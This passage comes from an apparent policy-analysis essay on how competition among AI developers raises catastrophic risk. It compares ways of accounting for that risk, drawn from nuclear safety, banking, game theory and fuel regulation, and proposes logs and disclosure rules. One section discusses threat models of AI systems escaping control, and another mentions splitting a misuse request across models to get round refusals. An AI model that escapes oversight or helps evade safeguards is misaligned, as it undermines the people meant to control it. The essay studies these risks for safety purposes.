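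Under Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs, having a rival may not make a firm faster. With the values used earlier, a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, and the hazard is 0.9. By their payoff formula, a firm whose rival stood still forever would get 0.53 from racing and 0.50 from keeping to the safe pace, per unit of current profit, so it would race. But the threat of a renewed race can hold two firms to the safe pace, and then the industry is safer with two firms than with either one alone.

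The result reverses if a better model mainly takes customers from the rival. A lone firm has no rival, so its profits might grow at rate 1 instead of 2. It would then get 0.40 from the safe pace and about 0.34 from racing, so it would not race, while two firms might still race each other. In this model, then, competition adds to the danger if most of the profits from a better model come from customers won from rivals. If most come from new spending, a monopolist has nearly as much reason to race as a competitor.

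### Shared flaws

Developers that build their models in similar ways may fail in similar ways. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, which can have the same weaknesses and biases. The models' training data also overlap a great deal, and some models are trained on text generated by other models. If two equally risky developers always fail together, their combined risk is half the sum of their separate risks.

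The hazard test measures only the chance of a catastrophe, not its size. Overlap between two models' failures can make a catastrophe less likely but may also make it more damaging, because when both models fail together, nobody has a sound system left to respond with.

Similarity between systems can also strengthen the race. In an example from Choi and colleagues, tests are perfect and each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A lone firm would test its system and release it only if it was safe, so its risk is zero. Two firms with independent risks may release early, with an 80 percent chance that at least one system is unsafe. If the systems are very similar, that chance is only 60 percent, but both firms are certain to release early.

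The separate risks in this example sum to zero, so the combined risk would exceed their sum even if the risks overlapped completely. This is the clearest case of superadditive risk in any of these models, but it depends on perfect tests. When tests miss some faults, a lone firm also carries some risk, and the ratio of the combined risk to the sum becomes finite.

### Lessons from a rival's mistakes

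A rival can also make a developer safer by making mistakes first. In Choi and colleagues' example of two systems with identical risks and imperfect tests, a firm that relies on its own tests has a 15 percent chance of releasing an unsafe system. If its rival releases first, that chance falls to zero. The rival's release lowers the firm's risk in this example, which makes the combined risk smaller than the sum of the separate risks.

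An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected developers to want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because the public and regulators would turn against the whole industry. The expert suggested a jointly owned insurer, which could set minimum standards, fund joint safety research and let the companies monitor one another's safety. A company that insured its rivals would have a direct interest in their precautions because it would lose money when they were careless.

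Learning of this kind requires an accident that the industry survives and that outsiders hear about. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), AI Futures Project proposes that companies share details of safety incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but thinks they are unlikely to do so on their own because it isn't in their competitive interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states is likely to promote secrecy and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Competition therefore weakens one of the effects that could keep the combined risk below the sum of the separate risks.

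### Misuse: an attacker may need only one tool

The misuse risks from different developers' models probably overlap a lot. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Someone who wanted that kind of help could have got it from any of several models and would have gained little from using them all.

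Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and each of three developers has filters that would let 100 of them through if it were alone in the market. The sum is 300. If every attacker tries all three models and the filters fail independently, 271 get help, because some attackers get past more than one developer's filters. If the same trick works on every model, only the same 100 get help. The total is below the sum in both cases.

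How careless developers would have to be to push the total above 300 depends on whether their filters fail against the same attackers. If the filters fail independently, the total passes 300 when each developer lets through 113 attackers instead of 100. If one trick gets past every filter, each developer would have to let through more than 300. Real filters are likely to fall somewhere in between, since similar models have similar weaknesses.

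Open-weight releases increase the overlap between developers' risks, since a second open model of the same ability adds very little misuse risk. But a rival's release may give attackers a dangerous ability sooner than they would otherwise have got it, leaving defenders less time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to keep weights private, names four other ways attackers might get a comparable model: a leak, theft, another developer's independent work and a release abroad. It proposes giving each its own hazard rate. That would show how long withholding a model delays attackers, but researchers would need records of which substitutes existed at the time of each release.

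Competition can also increase the number of attackers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover does. These conditions include how many people have access to powerful models, what those people want, and how closely others watch them. Rival companies lower prices and look for new users, so some people may get access who would not have had it from a single supplier. An attacker could also combine models, for example by asking one for a step that another refuses.

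The combined misuse risk from models of similar ability is probably smaller than the sum of their separate risks. The main exception is a race that gives attackers a new dangerous ability earlier than any developer would have alone, or that leads a company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. Most of the extra risk would then come from the first such release, not from the copies that followed.

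### Loss of control: each system can fail by itself

Each developer's training runs and internal tests create their own opportunities for a model to escape, so the combined risk of escape is closer to the sum of the separate risks than it is for misuse. If developers also react to their rivals, the combined risk rises above that sum.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how strongly states could react to each other. If officials see falling behind a rival as unacceptable, they might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI. The paper compares several powers doing this at once to a global game of Russian roulette.

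The combined risk is larger than the sum of the separate risks if rivalry leads each power to accept more risk than it would without a rival. The number of powers does not create this excess by itself. Suppose three powers each accept an independent 10 percent risk, for a combined risk of about 27 percent. If each would have accepted only 2 percent without a rival, the separate risks sum to about 6 percent, and the race makes the total about five times as large. If each would have accepted 10 percent anyway, the race adds nothing. The 2 percent figure is invented, but officials who justify a risk by pointing to a rival are implying that they would otherwise accept less.

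Two kinds of overlap could still outweigh the reaction. The first is Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that only the leader is dangerous, which would matter most if one developer were far ahead. But the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so the second and third models are often nearly as capable as the first, and each could probably do similar damage if it escaped. A hidden fault in a training method that every developer uses is the more serious possibility. In that case, the first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability will cause the disaster, and the others hardly change its probability. They could still change when it happens, and so how much people have learned about the fault by then.

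Reaction is therefore more likely to exceed overlap for loss of control than for misuse. This judgement relies on the assumption that a slower developer learns enough about safety to make up for its longer exposure. It also relies more on models than on observation, since no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind.

### Nobody observes a developer alone

The left side of the hazard test describes the actual world, but the sum on the right side depends on how researchers define hypothetical worlds.

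One choice is to imagine that a developer's rivals had never existed. In Gan's model, the rivals' chips then disappear and the lone developer keeps its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead keep the industry's resources fixed and divide them among the firms, so a lone firm would have all of them. It would put a larger share into safety than many small firms would, but it would also have far more computing power than any of them.

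Another choice is to imagine that the rivals exist but stand still, as in the calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs. The developer then still has competitors to take customers from. A third is to imagine that the rivals carry on as usual and the developer doesn't react to them, which comes closest to the definition of induced risk. A real company might not know what it would do in any of these cases, because it has planned around its rivals since it was founded.

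Estimates of risk don't solve this problem, because forecasters make them while the race is going on. Gan's 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project example that assumes three frontier companies developing AI at full speed. Dividing the cumulative hazard of 1.39 equally among the companies gives each 0.46, or a risk of about 37 percent. The three shares would add up to 1.39 whether or not the combined risk is larger than the sum of the separate risks, because each share already includes that company's reaction to the other two.

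In the same example, third-party checks on each company's risk could reduce the estimated total to around 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month on average for each of the three companies. Adding up the companies' risks is reasonable if assessors estimate each company's risk with its rivals present. But assessors then can't tell from those figures how much of a company's 1 percent comes from its own choices and how much from what its rivals did.

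Other estimates vary with forecasters' assumptions. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his most ambitious plan and 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. In cumulative hazard, the second figure is about 19 times the first. Not all of that gap comes from competition, because the plans also differ in how much safety work people do for other reasons. A single figure for "the risk from AI" therefore depends on a guess about how developers will treat each other, and anyone who uses it as the risk from one developer alone has already included some of the risk that comes from competition.

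## Can any method of risk accounting count the effect?

An estimate of one developer's risk usually combines the risk from what it would do anyway with the risk from what it does because of its rivals. Nuclear engineers, bank supervisors and environmental regulators have dealt with similar problems, and several of their methods could be applied to AI. Some estimate the total risk that the public faces now, and others estimate how much one more release adds. A few divide the risk among the developers, which matters for insurance, liability and fines.

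An example with invented figures helps compare the methods. Developers A and B each have a cumulative hazard of 0.10 for the coming year, and their failures are independent, so the total is 0.20. A then releases a stronger model, which by itself raises A's hazard by 0.03. B responds by cutting tests, A responds to B, and so on. When both have settled, A's hazard is 0.14 and B's is 0.12. The total is now 0.26, so A's release added 0.06, twice what it would have added if nobody had reacted. The chance of a catastrophe within the year has risen from about 18 to about 23 percent.

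### Adding up the developers' own estimates

The simplest method is to ask each developer for its hazard and add the answers. If both estimate after the reactions have settled, the sum is 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26, which is correct. If A updates its estimate for the new model but B's dates from the month before, the sum is 0.23, which omits half of the increase. Old estimates would be common, because the leader on Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks. If developers reported quarterly, the leader would change nearly twice between reports.

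Adding estimates is worse at showing how much risk A's release added. A's own assessment before launch covers only A's model, so it gives 0.03. An outsider could subtract the old total from the new one and get 0.06, but only if nothing else changed in the meantime. If B also found a better filter that cut its hazard by 0.02, the total would rise by 0.04, and the outsider couldn't tell a large reaction partly offset by an improvement from a smaller reaction without one.

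*The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) describes the same problem inside an investment firm that wants to know how much of its risk comes from each trader. The traders' separate risks don't add up to the firm's risk, because one trader's gains may offset another's losses, and one trader's losses may trigger another's.

AI developers also publish few risk figures that anyone could add together. A company that reports its model as below the Critical threshold has given a judgement about that one model, not a numerical estimate of hazard.

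### Common-cause failure models

A nuclear plant has spare pumps in case one fails. If each of two pumps has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But a flood or a badly written maintenance procedure can stop both at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of each pump's failures that come from shared causes. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of a software manual, explains. If β is 10 percent, both pumps fail about 1 time in 1,000, about ten times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

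For AI the correction lowers the total risk instead of raising it, because one developer's catastrophe is enough to harm everybody. Suppose that 20 percent of each developer's original hazard of 0.10 comes from a flaw that would strike both at once. The total is then 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.18 instead of 0.20. The beta factor therefore improves the estimate of the total if somebody can estimate β.

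The beta model does not count reactions. Replacing one pump with a faster one doesn't make the operators of the other pump skip its maintenance, so the model has no term for such a reaction. If an analyst used B's hazard from before A's release, the beta model would miss B's reaction, just as simple addition does. The model also records how often parts fail together, but not why.

This could lead to underestimating the risk. Suppose B cuts its testing after A's release and both developers have serious accidents in the same quarter. An analyst who sees only the dates might blame a shared flaw and raise β. A higher β lowers the calculated chance of at least one catastrophe, even though the danger has grown because each developer made the other less careful.

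### Risk analysis joined to game theory

*Interdependent Security*, by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2002; journal version 2003), models how one firm's carelessness changes another firm's choices. It starts with two airlines that must each decide whether to pay for a baggage screening system. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself. There is also a probability *t* that a bomb in one of its bags moves to the other airline and explodes there, because airlines don't re-examine transferred bags. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had been checked in at Malta and transferred twice.

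Let *L* be the loss from an explosion and *c* the cost of screening. If the other airline screens, screening is worth *pL*. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only *pL*(1 − *t*), since the plane may blow up anyway and can be destroyed only once. Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, t = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, which gives each airline these expected costs:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
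|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Don't screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by matching the other. If both screen, each pays 185. If neither does, each expects to lose 280.

The model can be used to calculate induced risk. Suppose both airlines screen, and A's cost then rises to 210, so that A stops screening regardless of what B does. B's cost is still 185, but with A no longer screening, screening is worth only 180 to B, so B stops too. B's chance of losing a plane rises from zero to 28 percent. A's unscreened bags would have added 10 percentage points even if B had kept screening. The other 18 come from B's decision to stop.

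B reacts here because its own care has become less valuable to it, not because it is losing customers or racing for a prize. A developer could reason the same way if it expected a rival's system to cause a disaster that would ruin both companies.

The effect of extra firms depends on how the harm spreads. One bomb can destroy only one plane, so adding unscreened airlines barely changes what screening is worth. With ten airlines and the same figures, an airline will screen on its own if the cost is below 180.9, almost the same as with two. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, the owner of one of ten unprotected machines will pay at most 77.5 for protection, and this amount falls towards zero as the network grows. A catastrophe from an escaped AI model would resemble the virus, since it would harm other developers however many there were.

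Vaccination gives the opposite reaction, because a person has more reason to get a vaccine when fewer other people have had it. If AI worked like this, a careless release by developer A would make developer B more careful.

Because the firms in this model react to each other, a small penalty can have a large effect. In the airline example, a fine of just over 5 for not screening makes screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms with different costs and risks, and shows when a change by one firm leads the others to change too. A regulator who counted only each firm's own risk would miss these opportunities.

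*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (Hausken, 2002) connects this approach to engineers' system diagrams. In a series system, which fails if any part fails, the people responsible for the parts often face a coordination game, in which each takes care if the others do. If the system's safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, they often face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by leaving the effort to others. The AI industry might fit either description, because one developer's failure may be enough to cause a disaster, but each developer's safety research may also add to shared knowledge. Reassurance about a rival can be enough to restore care in a coordination game, but a prisoner's dilemma needs fines or binding rules.

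Engineers have combined game theory with risk analysis mainly to study physical and computer networks. *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) surveys this work. For AI, the combined method could estimate the total risk and the effect of one more release, and would help to divide the blame among developers. But it would require knowing what precautions cost each developer, how much each would lose in a catastrophe, and what each believes about the others. Developers publish none of this information.

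### The reaction multiplier

A much smaller model needs only one number. Let *q* be the fraction of its rival's added risk that each firm passes on. If A's release adds one unit of hazard, B responds by adding *q* units. A responds to B's increase by adding *q* × *q*, and B responds again. The total is

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q).

In the running example, q is 0.5 and A's release adds 0.03 directly. The total increase is therefore 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, with 0.04 in A's systems and 0.02 in B's.

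The last column below includes only the rounds that would fit into about a year if each response took seven weeks.

| Fraction passed on, q | Total from one unit of added hazard | Total after about a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.7 |

If q is negative, rivals become more careful, and a release is less dangerous than it would seem without counting their reactions. If q is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so hazard would keep rising until something outside the formula stopped it, such as firms running out of tests to cut.

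The multiplier is very sensitive to q when q is high. An error of 0.1 makes little difference when q is 0.2, but mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 doubles the multiplier. Uncertainty about q also raises the expected total. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average multiplier is about 3.1, compared with 2 at the average q of 0.5.

The total also grows with the number of developers. If each of N developers responds to each rival's added risk by adding a fraction q of that amount, one initial unit of added risk leads to a total of 1/(1 − (N − 1)q) units. When q is 0.2, the total is 1.25 units with two developers and 5 with five.

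Nobody has measured q for AI, but Gan's model of three competing developers implies a figure. When one of them slows almost to a halt, its own cumulative hazard falls by about 0.44, and its two rivals' hazards together fall by about 0.10 in response, a little over a fifth as much. In Gan's main case, the implied reaction to a slight slowdown is zero.

In the same model, three racing developers create about 11 times the hazard of three unaffected ones. One more step by a rival changes little by comparison, because Gan's developers already move fast in expectation of a fast race. The multiplier therefore measures how much hazard one release adds to a race already under way, not how much the whole race creates, so a q near zero would not show that competition is harmless.

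The formula also treats every reaction as proportional, but real reactions come in jumps. A company either moves its launch date or doesn't, and it may ignore five small releases and then move the date after the sixth. An average q could therefore be fairly accurate across many releases but badly wrong for any one of them.

### Conditional risk in banking

In the 2008 financial crisis, losses at some banks spread to others that had looked safe, and bank supervisors afterward faced a similar problem. Banks usually measure risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely, such as in the worst 1 percent of weeks. VaR describes one bank at a time. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier proposed measuring the whole financial system's VaR given that a particular bank is in some state.

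Their main figure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress minus its value at risk when the bank is having a median week. If the system's worst-case loss is 5 percent in the bank's median week and 9 percent when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 4 points. The measure tracks how the system's risk changes with the bank's condition, which can differ from how the bank's risk changes with the system's. For example, a venture capital firm may suffer badly whenever the system does, but its own failure may hardly affect the system.

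An AI version would compare B's hazard in the weeks after A's releases with B's hazard in ordinary weeks. In the running example the difference is 0.02, which is how much B's hazard has risen. No other established measure comes as close to the definition of induced risk.

AI is far from having the data that Adrian and Brunnermeier's method needs. They used weekly share returns for 1,823 financial institutions from 1971 to 2013, with at least 260 weeks of returns for each. The longest series ran for 2,209 weeks, which gives 22 weeks in the worst 1 percent. At one change of lead every seven weeks, 260 weeks of AI history would contain about 37 changes. The stock market also prices banks' losses every week, so researchers can extrapolate from bad weeks to terrible ones. AI has no similar weekly series for the risk of catastrophe, so researchers would have to use a substitute such as testing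 hours.

Even with good data, ΔCoVaR doesn't establish causes. Two banks may fall together because one caused losses at the other or because both had lent to the same housing market. AI developers could likewise release models in the same month because they had all received a new generation of chips. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that regulators shouldn't use the measure as an explicit target or to set taxes. It can still give a useful warning. Their forward-looking version, calculated with data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the differences in spillover risk that appeared during the crisis.

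They also work out how shocks pass back and forth between two groups of banks. If one group takes on a fraction *x* of the other's loss, and the other takes on a fraction *y* of its loss, each group's original shock grows by a factor of 1/(1 − xy). With both fractions at 0.5, the factor is 1.33, which is why A's 0.03 becomes 0.04 in the running example. The original shocks can't be observed directly. They explain that a causal claim is possible only within a specific model, so a causal estimate of q would need one too.

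### Dividing the total

Dividing the risk between two developers requires a rule for sharing the part that neither would have caused alone. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for dividing the gains from teamwork. Each member gets the average of what it adds to every group it could join, with each group size counted equally. Tarashev and colleagues illustrate it with three parties who produce 4 units each on their own. A and B together produce 9, A and C 10, B and C 11, and all three 15. A adds 4 on its own, an average of 5.5 when it joins one other party, and 4 when it joins both, so its share is their average, 4.5. B's share is 5 and C's is 5.5, for a total of 15.

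Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, point out that the rule splits the risk from an interaction equally between the two institutions involved, and that the shares add up to the total risk. The banks' CoVaRs don't add up to the system's value at risk.

For the running example, treat A's release and B's readiness to react as the two contributions. A's release without a reaction adds 0.03. B's readiness to react adds nothing if A doesn't release. Together they add 0.06, so the interaction is worth 0.03 and each developer takes half of it. Other rules give different shares:

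| Rule | A's share | B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose systems would fail | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| How much would disappear if that developer had acted differently | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Shapley value | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.06 |

The right rule depends on its purpose. Tarashev and colleagues distinguish an institution's contribution to the risk from its share of the losses in a crisis. An insurer that pays for accidents involving A's models needs A's share of the losses, so it would charge for 0.04. A regulator that wants to limit the danger needs each developer's contribution. These contributions add up to more than the total risk, but each one reflects the full effect of a developer's own choice, which the developer would need to weigh before acting.

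Shapley values require a risk figure for every possible group of developers. Five developers form 31 groups, and 20 form more than a million. Tarashev and colleagues were able to apply the method to 20 large banks because a single formula gave the risk of any group from the banks' sizes, chances of default and exposure to shared shocks. In that kind of model, removing one bank doesn't change the others' chances of default. For AI, the method would divide the effect of a reaction only if the figure for each group already accounted for how its members would behave without the rest, and nobody can observe that.

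Analysts who disagree about q can each calculate the shares and then average them, weighting each model by how much they trust it. The averaged shares will still add up to the averaged total, which is useful in an uncertain field.

### Ethanol and the farmer on another continent

California already charges companies for the way others react to their products. Its Low Carbon Fuel Standard gives each fuel a carbon intensity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy. Corn ethanol looks cleaner than petrol if one counts only emissions from the farm, the factory and the engine. But when ethanol plants buy corn, its price rises, and farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland for new fields, which releases carbon. In 2008, researchers used a worldwide agricultural model to estimate the effect of this indirect land-use change. They found that corn ethanol nearly doubled greenhouse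 emissions over 30 years compared with petrol. Earlier studies had suggested a saving of about 20 percent.

This has the same structure as induced risk, with the ethanol producer as A and the farmer who clears the forest as B. In its 2011 table of fuels, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) listed "Direct Emissions" and "Land Use or Other Indirect Effect" in separate columns and added them to get the total. The indirect value applied to biofuels made from food crops, according to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*.

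The indirect values were large enough to change the result. *Review of Low Carbon Fuel Standard Initial Statement of Reasons (ISOR)*, an industry response to the original proposal, gives corn ethanol's direct emissions as 50 to 69 grams and its indirect emissions as 30. Petrol's figure is about 95. Ethanol was clearly cleaner than petrol on direct emissions alone, but adding the indirect value raised its range to 80 to 99, and the worst kinds of ethanol lost their advantage.

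CARB has had trouble settling the figure. According to Growth Energy (2025), an ethanol trade group, CARB's estimate fell from 35 to 32 and then to 30 as it prepared the 2009 rule, and to 19.8 in a later revision, which still applies. Leland, Hoekman and Liu (2018), in *Review of modifications to indirect land use change modeling*, found that CARB had changed many parts of its approach between the 2009 rule and the 2015 version. The estimate fell by a third after the 2009 rule because the model changed, not because the actual effect on forests shrank by that much.

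Ethanol producers think the current figure is still far too high. In November 2025, as CARB held a forum on the subject, the farm news service DTN (2025) reported on a study for the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group. The study estimated that California's values overstate emissions by 300 to 400 percent. Taken literally, this would put the right figure for corn ethanol at about 4 or 5 grams instead of 19.8. The study's funders would gain from a lower value, so the claim needs independent checking, but other estimates have also come out near 4.

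The dispute bears on AI in two ways. First, a regulator can count other people's reactions against a fuel producer using a modelled average, without tracing any particular field to any particular ethanol plant. The rule has done so for more than a decade while experts argued about what the average should be. Second, experts can disagree widely even where the evidence is good. Economists have long records of crop prices and planted land from many countries, and millions of farmers whose separate decisions average out, whereas researchers studying AI have a handful of companies, each of which plans around the others.

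Charging A for B's reaction may also be unfair. California can't regulate a farmer in another country, so it charges the company it can regulate. If A and B are both in California, the state could simply require B to keep testing. Charging A as well might discourage a careful company from releasing a good product because its rival is reckless, and B might care less about its own behaviour if it believed A would be charged for it. The ethanol approach makes most sense for a developer whose rivals are abroad.

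An account that used such charges would also need to avoid counting the same harm twice. If Brazil counts the carbon from its own cleared forest and California includes the same carbon in the emissions it assigns to ethanol, the two accounts together exceed the real emissions. The same would happen if A's safety report included the risk A induced in B while B's report included all the risk from B's systems.

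### What each method gives

| Method | Total (0.26 in the example) | Added by A's release (0.06) | Division between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding developers' estimates | Right if both are current and failures are independent | 0.03 from A's own assessment | By whose systems would fail |
| Beta factor | Corrects for shared flaws | Misses reactions | No |
| Game theory and risk analysis | Yes, if costs and beliefs are known | Yes, on the same condition | Only with an added rule |
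| Reaction multiplier | No | Yes, if q is known | Only with an added rule |
| CoVaR | No | B's part only, and not its cause | No |
| Shapley value | Divides a total from elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Indirect charge, as for ethanol | No | Yes, if a model of reactions exists | Charges all of it to A |

A full account would have to combine several of these methods. An assessor could use game theory or a measured q to estimate A's effect on B, a beta factor to remove the overlap, and Shapley values to divide the result. Every version depends on an estimate of how developers react, and no study has yet measured those reactions from real launches.

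### The records that AI would need

The most basic record lists the dates of each developer's testing periods and the plan it had before its rival acted. The dates alone aren't enough to calculate the risk, because the effect of lost weeks depends on how quickly testing finds faults. In the opening example, losing eight weeks of testing raised firm B's chance of shipping a faulty model by 7.6 percentage points if testing found faults slowly, but by only about 1.2 if it found them quickly.

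Suppose that one such fault in ten leads to a catastrophe, and that A's release added 0.03 to A's own hazard. B's reaction then adds either about 0.0076, which makes q 0.25 and the multiplier 1.34, or about 0.0012, which makes q 0.04 and the multiplier 1.04. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know when in the testing period each fault was found. Developers could record the timing without revealing what the fault was.

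The US database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants offers a model for the second record, a log of loosened safeguards with the reasons for them. According to a guide to the database from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the event reports that plants file and other records of equipment failure. The laboratory staff, not the plants, decide which events involved a shared cause and code them into the database. Analysts then use it to estimate figures such as β.

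An outside classifier would matter even more in AI, because a company that shortened its tests after a rival's launch would prefer to attribute the change to automation, and might be partly right. A log entry could include the date, the safeguard or test that changed, the earlier plan, the stated reason, the rival releases in the preceding weeks, and whether the company later restored the old standard. An outside assessor could then compare the stated reason with internal messages, such as those in which OpenAI executives told worried employees that tests had to move quickly.

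The log would also have to include cases in which a rival launched and the developer changed nothing or became more careful. If it included only cases of loosened safeguards, every entry would be evidence of a positive reaction, and the estimate of q would be too high. The log would therefore include both OpenAI's tightening in August 2026 and the launch it brought forward in December 2025.

Until such records exist, assessors have to estimate q by judgement. They could ask forecasters how much a given launch would change a rival's testing or release date, as OpenAI did in a limited way before releasing GPT-4, and later compare the forecasts with what happened. They should report a range for q, because the multiplier rises so steeply at high values of q that a single best guess would understate the expected risk.

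### What disclosure law asks for

California's SB-53 requires part of the log. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This covers rewrites such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but not a company's decision to cut testing from four weeks to one while keeping its rules the same.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the California law also requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to say when testing began and ended. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. These quarterly summaries could help with outdated estimates, but they don't have to include a figure that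 anyone could add to another company's.

The European Union's code of practice goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep a dated list of changes to their safety frameworks, explaining how and why they made each one. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, covering their reasons for going ahead and the access and resources that evaluators had. Regulators could probably work out testing times from such a report, but outsiders couldn't, because signatories don't have to publish more than a summary.

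New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports will help show which faults testing missed, but not how long the testing lasted.

None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to state whether a rival's launch affected its testing, or to estimate how its own launch will affect rivals. A developer that changes its framework can mention competition in its published justification, as Anthropic did, but one that cuts its tests without changing its framework has no such justification to publish.
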